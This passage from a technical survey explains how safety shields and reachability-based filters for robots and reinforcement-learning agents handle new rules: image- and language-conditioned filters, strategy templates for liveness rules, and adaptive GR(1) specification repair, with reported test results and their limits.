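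Training uses random images from the world model's data as rules, so the network learns a value for each combination of scene and forbidden image. Agrawal and colleagues prove that subtracting δ from every margin lowers every exact value by δ, just as requiring the car to stop 2 metres short of the wall would lower all its values by 2. Users can therefore set the threshold after training, and change it to enlarge or shrink the forbidden region without retraining the network.

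### How AnySafe compares with filters for one rule

Agrawal and colleagues first tested AnySafe on a simulated car that must avoid a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres. They compared each filter's judgement of which states are safe with an accurate grid solution. They also started the car in 250 truly safe states and recorded how often the learned fallback policy kept it safe:

| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
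|---|---|---|
| Exact state, one rule | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Exact state, any rule | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Images, one rule | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Images, any rule (AnySafe) | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states. AnySafe comes close to the filter trained for one rule, so taking the rule as an input lowers accuracy only slightly here too. But its false-positive rate, which appears to be the share of unsafe states that it classed as safe, was 8.2 per cent, twice that of the one-rule filter. Its fallback policy also failed in 7.6 per cent of runs from states where an ideal controller would have succeeded.

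The threshold worked as intended. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it for circles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. These distances include a small margin they added to the threshold.

The AnySafe paper also tested its method on a robot arm that swept small objects across a table, with an image showing where the objects must not end up. For comparison, it trained a separate filter for each of three fixed regions and, for each new image, used the filter for the closest region. Across 30 recorded sweeps, AnySafe let the objects into the forbidden region in fewer than 2 per cent of states and did better than the fixed filters. This comparison favours AnySafe, because many of the images did not exactly match any of the three regions. On the three regions themselves, AnySafe's values were similar to those of the fixed filters. When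 the image showed a place between two regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

The statistical guarantee covers only the similarity measure, which may still miss up to a tenth of true failures at the 10 per cent miss rate used for the arm. The guarantee does not cover whether the value function correctly predicts that an action will lead to a failure. Agrawal and colleagues apply the threshold to the learned value anyway and assume its errors are small. They also limit the method to rules shown in images like those in the training data.

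### A rule given as a sentence

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, replaced the image with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". They compared one general filter with a set of filters for single objects. When a simulated arm moved a block using camera images, it hit a forbidden object in 76 per cent of runs without a filter, 56 per cent with the single-object filters and 46 per cent with the general one. In a wiping task where the filters received the exact positions of objects, the single-object filters did better, at 18 per cent against 48 per cent for the general one. Each figure comes from only 50 scenes.

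The general filter worked less well with unfamiliar objects. In a separate test where the arm headed straight for the forbidden object, the collision rate rose from 26 to 52 per cent when the objects had not appeared in training. Recognizing failures is also difficult. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether an image showed a violation, and the most accurate model overall detected only 56 per cent of violations.

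Tabbara and colleagues contrast their method with a 2025 navigation system by Santos and colleagues, which uses a vision-language model to update the forbidden region and then recomputes the reachability solution during operation. Recomputing takes longer, but it doesn't depend on a network generalizing to an unfamiliar rule.

### Why the errors matter more than their size suggests

Derajić points out that a network that closely fits the exact value function does not have the same guarantees. Sahin and colleagues therefore call their filter an "uncertified certificate". A network can be accurate in almost every state and still be wrong about the few states near the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to decide whether to intervene.

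Designers can test a learned filter on many simulated runs and raise its threshold until the failure rate is demonstrably low, but each calibration usually covers only one rule. In one comparison, the calibration used 75,683 runs to limit the failure rate to 0.1 per cent. A robot that has just detected a new obstacle has no time to repeat this calibration. Sahin and colleagues note that covering a continuous range of rules needs further work.

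That comparison comes from Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, who tried to make the errors fall on the safe side. They show that the usual training method is biased the other way. Many functions can satisfy the reachability equation almost everywhere, and for obstacle avoidance without disturbances, all of them are at or above the true value. Their network instead learns a function W that should meet two conditions:

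- W never exceeds the margin.
- From every state where W is not negative, some action keeps W from falling.

If both conditions hold, every state that W classes as safe is safe. The robot can keep taking the action that stops W from falling, so W never becomes negative, and neither does the margin, which is never less than W. Jang and Xiao build the first condition into the network, which can only subtract from the margin. They only train the network to meet the second, using a program that searches for violations and feeds them back into training, so they claim no formal guarantee.

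The network was tested on a simulated car among circular obstacles, alongside six other methods that handle changing obstacles. It can take in up to six nearby obstacles. In the nine settings that stayed within this limit, it classed no unsafe state as safe and had no collisions, while recognizing 97 to almost 100 per cent of the safe states. Each of the other methods classed some unsafe states as safe or had collisions. In more crowded settings, the program merges neighbouring obstacles into larger circles, and the network recognized 86 to 94 per cent of the safe states. It also classed a few unsafe states as safe, all involving merged circles larger than any in training. A separate check flagged these inputs as outside the trained range.

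One of the six methods stored a value function for each obstacle and took the lowest of their values. This has the same flaw as a product of shields from which dead ends have not been removed, since the car may be able to avoid each obstacle individually but not all of them together. Even when Jang and Xiao made the single-obstacle values almost exact, 1.3 per cent of runs in scenes with dead ends led to a collision.

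Jang and Xiao's network took about five hours to train. It then needed at most 10 milliseconds to prepare a new scene and about 1 millisecond to evaluate a state on an ordinary processor, whereas the dynamic shield of Corsi and colleagues can take seconds for each new map. But the network covers only the next second and assumes no disturbances, while the dynamic shield's proof covers disturbances and has no time limit.

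## Rules that demand progress, and rules nobody prepared for

Every rule so far has been about where the machine must never be. A warehouse robot may also have to keep returning to its charging station. This is a liveness rule, and the robot breaks it by putting off the visit forever. The construction from stored shields does not work for liveness rules.

### A rule that no finite run can break

Suppose the robot is at a junction J, where it can "work", which takes it round an aisle and back to J, or "charge", which takes it to the station and back. The rule is that it must charge infinitely often.

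The robot can still charge next time no matter how long it has worked, so no finite run breaks the rule. A shield that steps in only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable will therefore never block "work". The backward computation can keep the robot where it can still reach the station, but it cannot make the robot go there.

Like the rule that a car must eventually set off, this rule has no most permissive controller. The robot may do any finite number of rounds of work before it charges, but a controller that allowed every such number would also let it work forever without charging.

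The theorem about combining safety shields therefore does not apply. Storing one particular controller per rule does not solve the problem, because two such controllers may have no action in common even where the machine could obey both rules. This happens with the one-action controllers on the toy road.

### Strategy templates

A list of allowed actions for each state cannot express "not forever". A strategy template can, because it also restricts what may happen infinitely often. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, use such templates to build shields for learned policies. Their conference paper is the published version of a preprint that Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) released under the same main title. A template has three parts, each made up of pairs of a state and an action:

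- Unsafe actions, which the machine must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
- Live groups. If the machine visits the states of a group infinitely often, it must also take actions from that group infinitely often.

The template for the charging rule has one live group, which contains only "charge" at J. A controller that always charges after n rounds of work follows this template, however large n is, but a controller that works forever does not. Co-live actions come from rules such as "eventually stay out of the workshop", under which the robot may enter only finitely many more times.

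Every policy that follows a winning template satisfies the rule if it starts in a state from which the rule can be met. Templates exist for all ω-regular rules, which include safety rules, liveness rules and combinations of the two. To compute a template, a program gives each state a number, chosen so that a run satisfies the rule exactly when the highest number that appears infinitely often is even. For the charging rule, the station gets 2 and every other state gets 1. According to Anand and colleagues, computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than finding a single strategy. The worst-case time grows roughly as the number of states raised to the power of the highest number, so templates for rules that need many numbers can take much longer to compute.

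The program needs information about which states can follow each action, but not about how likely they are. Designers can choose between a guarantee that holds whatever happens and one that holds with probability 1.

### Raising the odds after every missed chance

The shield of Anand and colleagues works on policies that choose actions at random, with a probability for each. At every step it adjusts these probabilities:

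1. It sets the weight of every unsafe action to zero.
2. From the weight of each co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the machine has already taken that action.
3. To the weight of each live action, it adds γ times the number of chances the machine has missed, meaning visits to the group's states since it last took an action from the group.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, removes every action whose share is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

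The number γ is the enforcement parameter. Suppose the policy at J gives "work" a probability of 0.8 and "charge" 0.2, and θ is 0.1. The published formula does not cover actions without a constraint, such as "work", so assume that "work" keeps its weight of 0.8. After n missed chances, the probability of charging is

(0.2 + γn) / (1 + γn),

until the threshold removes "work":

| Missed chances | Probability of charging, γ = 0.1 | Probability of charging, γ = 0.5 |
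|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% |
| 3 | 38% | 68% |
| 14 | 67% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | cannot occur |

With γ = 0.5, the share of "work" falls to 0.1 after 14 missed chances. The shield then removes "work", so the robot has to charge, and the count returns to zero. The robot rarely misses that many chances. The chance that it works on its first three visits is 51 per cent without a shield, 39 per cent with γ = 0.1 and 17 per cent with γ = 0.5.

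The threshold limits the wait, because without it "work" would always keep some probability. But the threshold can also remove the action that makes progress. If the policy gives "charge" only 2 per cent, the shield discards it on the first visit, then restores it on the second because of the missed chance.

If a controller puts all its probability on an unsafe action, the shield has nothing to rescale. Anand and colleagues avoid this by first adding a small probability to every action.

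Operators can change γ while the robot is running, for instance by raising it when the battery runs low. A small γ leaves the policy nearly undisturbed, but the robot then rarely visits the station. Anand and colleagues prove that, over any fixed number of steps, designers can choose γ and θ so that no history that could still satisfy the rule has its probability reduced by more than a chosen amount. The long-run average reward can also stay as close to the original as the designers like, provided the machine can keep moving between the places that earn reward and those the rule requires.

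### When another rule arrives

To add a rule, a program merges its template with the current one. The merged template is free of conflict if two conditions hold:

- Every state has an action that is neither unsafe nor co-live.
- Every state in a live group has such an action within the group.

Suppose the robot must also keep returning to a loading dock, which it can reach from J. The two rules merge without conflict. Each has its own live group and count, so a trip to the dock counts as a missed chance to charge and makes charging more likely next time. But if a new safety rule closes the only lane to the station, "charge" becomes unsafe and its live group has no usable action left. The program then has to look for a different template, which may not exist.

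Templates also handle faults. If an action fails permanently, the program marks it as unsafe and resolves any conflicts. If it fails only now and then, the shield excludes it while it is unavailable.

The guarantee carries over to the merged template only if, when the update happens, the machine is in a state from which it can satisfy all the rules together. This is the usual handover condition. A car at column 4 of the toy road stays there forever, so it cannot satisfy a new rule that it must keep visiting column 0. Keeping the old shield until the new one fits would not help, because the car will never reach a state where it does.

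Anand and colleagues point out that most robots can retrace their path, so a new liveness rule does not shrink the region where all rules can be met. It did not shrink in their own tests with rules that arrived one at a time, so those tests did not include a difficult handover.

### Tests on grids, in a kitchen and on the moon

The main test, FactoryBot, uses 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells along each side. Anand and colleagues first computed a policy that maximized average reward and ignored the region the robot would have to keep visiting. They then added the shield and recorded visits and reward over 100,000 steps. The rewards lay close to the region in 194 grids, and 70 to 90 per cent of the grid's side length away from it in the other 189.

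As γ rose, the robot visited the region more often and earned less. Both effects were stronger in the grids with distant rewards, where each visit kept the robot away from the rewards for longer.

If the robot can reach every cell from every other, a policy that gives every action some probability will visit the region infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. In such grids, the shield only makes visits more frequent. Anand and colleagues therefore compared it with a method that makes the policy more random. At a similar reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often, and added randomness never raised the visits above a low level. Added randomness is a weak baseline, but the closest earlier tool for enforcing liveness was not publicly available.

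The second test measured computing time in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. The shield made them keep producing soups from an additional recipe. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and the computation took about an hour for those with millions of states. Anand and colleagues ran the computation once, before operation.

In the third test, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad at a random position. Its policy had learned to land safely, but not on the pad. The table shows the results of 200 landings:

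| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| Safety and liveness | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the craft from leaving the area or landing beside the pad, but only the liveness shield steered it towards the pad. Neither shield gave a guarantee here, because both reduced the craft's eight-dimensional state to a 60 by 60 grid of positions on which every command moves the craft by one cell.

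### When an assumption turns out to be false

A dynamic shield assumes, for example, that obstacles stand still. If one moves, no rule in the prepared family describes the situation. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites the specification during operation when an assumption fails.

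A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the system meets its guarantees". Both sides can contain starting conditions, rules for every step, and goals that must be met again and again. GR(1) can express less than full linear temporal logic, but the time to compute a controller grows only polynomially. For the full logic, it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

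Their first example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two guarantees:

- If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

It also assumes that two steps of pumping bring the water down and that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump must be both on and off at the next step, so the shield has no action to allow.

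The repair proceeds as follows:

1. A monitor compares every step with the assumptions. When one fails, the program pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples. Here the example is the record of the run so far.
3. A second program, the synthesizer, checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees. If so, it computes the new shield.
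4. Otherwise it produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program weakens the guarantees so that this behaviour no longer counts as a violation, and the check starts again.

In the mine example, the simplest way to weaken the assumption is to remove it, so high water and methane may now occur together. According to the synthesizer's check, the environment can then force a violation of the guarantees, so one of them must be weakened. The choice depends on which danger is worse. Georgescu and colleagues consider running the pump when methane is present the greater danger, so they change the first guarantee to "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step".

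An engineer can read the old and new specifications and see what changed. But the repair can only weaken a guarantee, so it cannot add a prohibition that nobody wrote down. To add one, someone has to state the new rule and have a shield computed, as users of the FactoryBot program do when they draw a new wall on the screen.

### What holds during and after a repair

No guarantee holds from the time an assumption fails until the new shield is ready. Georgescu and colleagues warn that continuing with the old shield during that time could soon lead to an accident. Pausing the agent is harmless in a simulation, but in a real mine water would keep flowing in during the pause.

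They report no repair times. They expect repairs to be fast enough to run during operation but acknowledge that the loop between the two programs can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

Once the repair is complete, the new assumptions fit everything observed so far, and some controller can meet the new guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the machine's current state lies in the new shield's domain, so the handover cannot fail. However, the repair may have made this true by changing the rule. Suppose a submarine is 20 steps from the surface with 30 units of oxygen, and its consumption rises from one unit a step to two. It now needs 40 units, so no shield can stop it from running out before it surfaces. A repair can succeed only by weakening the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen.

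The repaired shield also handles liveness differently from the templates of Anand and colleagues. It blocks actions that would put a recurring goal out of reach but does not make the agent pursue the goal, so at junction J it would let the robot work forever.

### Two tests of repair

In the mine test, high water and methane never coincided during training but could do so afterwards. The reward counted the costs of electricity, switching and high water, so all scores are negative. The averages for the learned agents cover ten training runs with 20 test episodes each:

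| Controller | Reward after training | Episodes that obeyed the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy for the original rule | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed strategy for the repaired rule | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learned agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned agent, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learned agent, repaired shield | −765 | 100% |

When the original shield had no action to allow, it let through whatever the agent proposed. This happened in only about 1 per cent of steps, but it caused a violation in every episode. Repair removed these violations and reduced reward only slightly. The learned agent also did much better than the fixed strategy for the same rule, because the shield let it pump early when electricity was cheap.

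The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for air. The submarine used one unit of oxygen per step during training. In the test, consumption doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 of 64 units, a level the researchers chose so that no guarantee would need weakening. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and in none with the adaptive one. However, its average score with the adaptive shield was 59, down from 225 in training. An agent whose shield had allowed for the higher consumption from the start scored 76, but the difference between 59 and 76 was well within the statistical error. The agents may have memorized a route that no longer worked, and Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the agents might need retraining.

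These results show that the right shield restores compliance, but they provide little evidence about repairing a shield under pressure. Georgescu and colleagues designed both violations themselves, and they describe the Seaquest program as switching to the repaired shield once it observes the faster oxygen consumption. CPO and PPOLag, two methods that train agents to respect limits without a shield, also never ran out of oxygen in Seaquest, though an agent could achieve this by staying near the surface.

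### When no shield exists for the revealed rule

A specification is unrealizable if no controller can satisfy it, and a counter-strategy shows why. Georgescu and colleagues' mine specification became unrealizable when they added a liveness rule requiring that high water always eventually clear. In the counter-strategy, methane stays in the mine forever, so the pump never runs.

Engineers can respond by weakening the rule or by adding an assumption that excludes the counter-strategy. Georgescu and colleagues assumed that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. This makes the specification realizable, but if the methane stays, the water will too. The monitor cannot detect that this assumption is false either, because no finite run violates it. It can only warn the engineers when a methane-free period is long overdue.

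A program could explain a dynamic shield's failure by finding a minimal set of clashing rules. It would leave out one revealed rule at a time and combine the stored shields for the others. If the combined shield still did not cover the machine's state, the program would discard that rule permanently. Otherwise, it would put the rule back. One pass is enough because removing rules can only enlarge the shield's domain. Suppose the car on the toy road is at L1, with lorries ahead at L3 and R3 and a third behind it at R0. The program would discard the rule about R0 and report the other two. With 50 revealed rules and 2 seconds for each combination, the search would take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot but would still help an engineer investigate the failure afterwards.

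The machine must still act in the meantime. Shields that tolerate risk can choose the least risky action, and a learned value function can identify the action that reduces the safety margin least. A shield for absolute rules could get a similar ranking from its backward computation if it stored the round in which each state dropped out of the safe set. States that drop out later leave more time before a violation becomes unavoidable. The shield could then choose the action whose worst outcome dropped out last, which would leave the most time for an obstacle to move or a person to take over.
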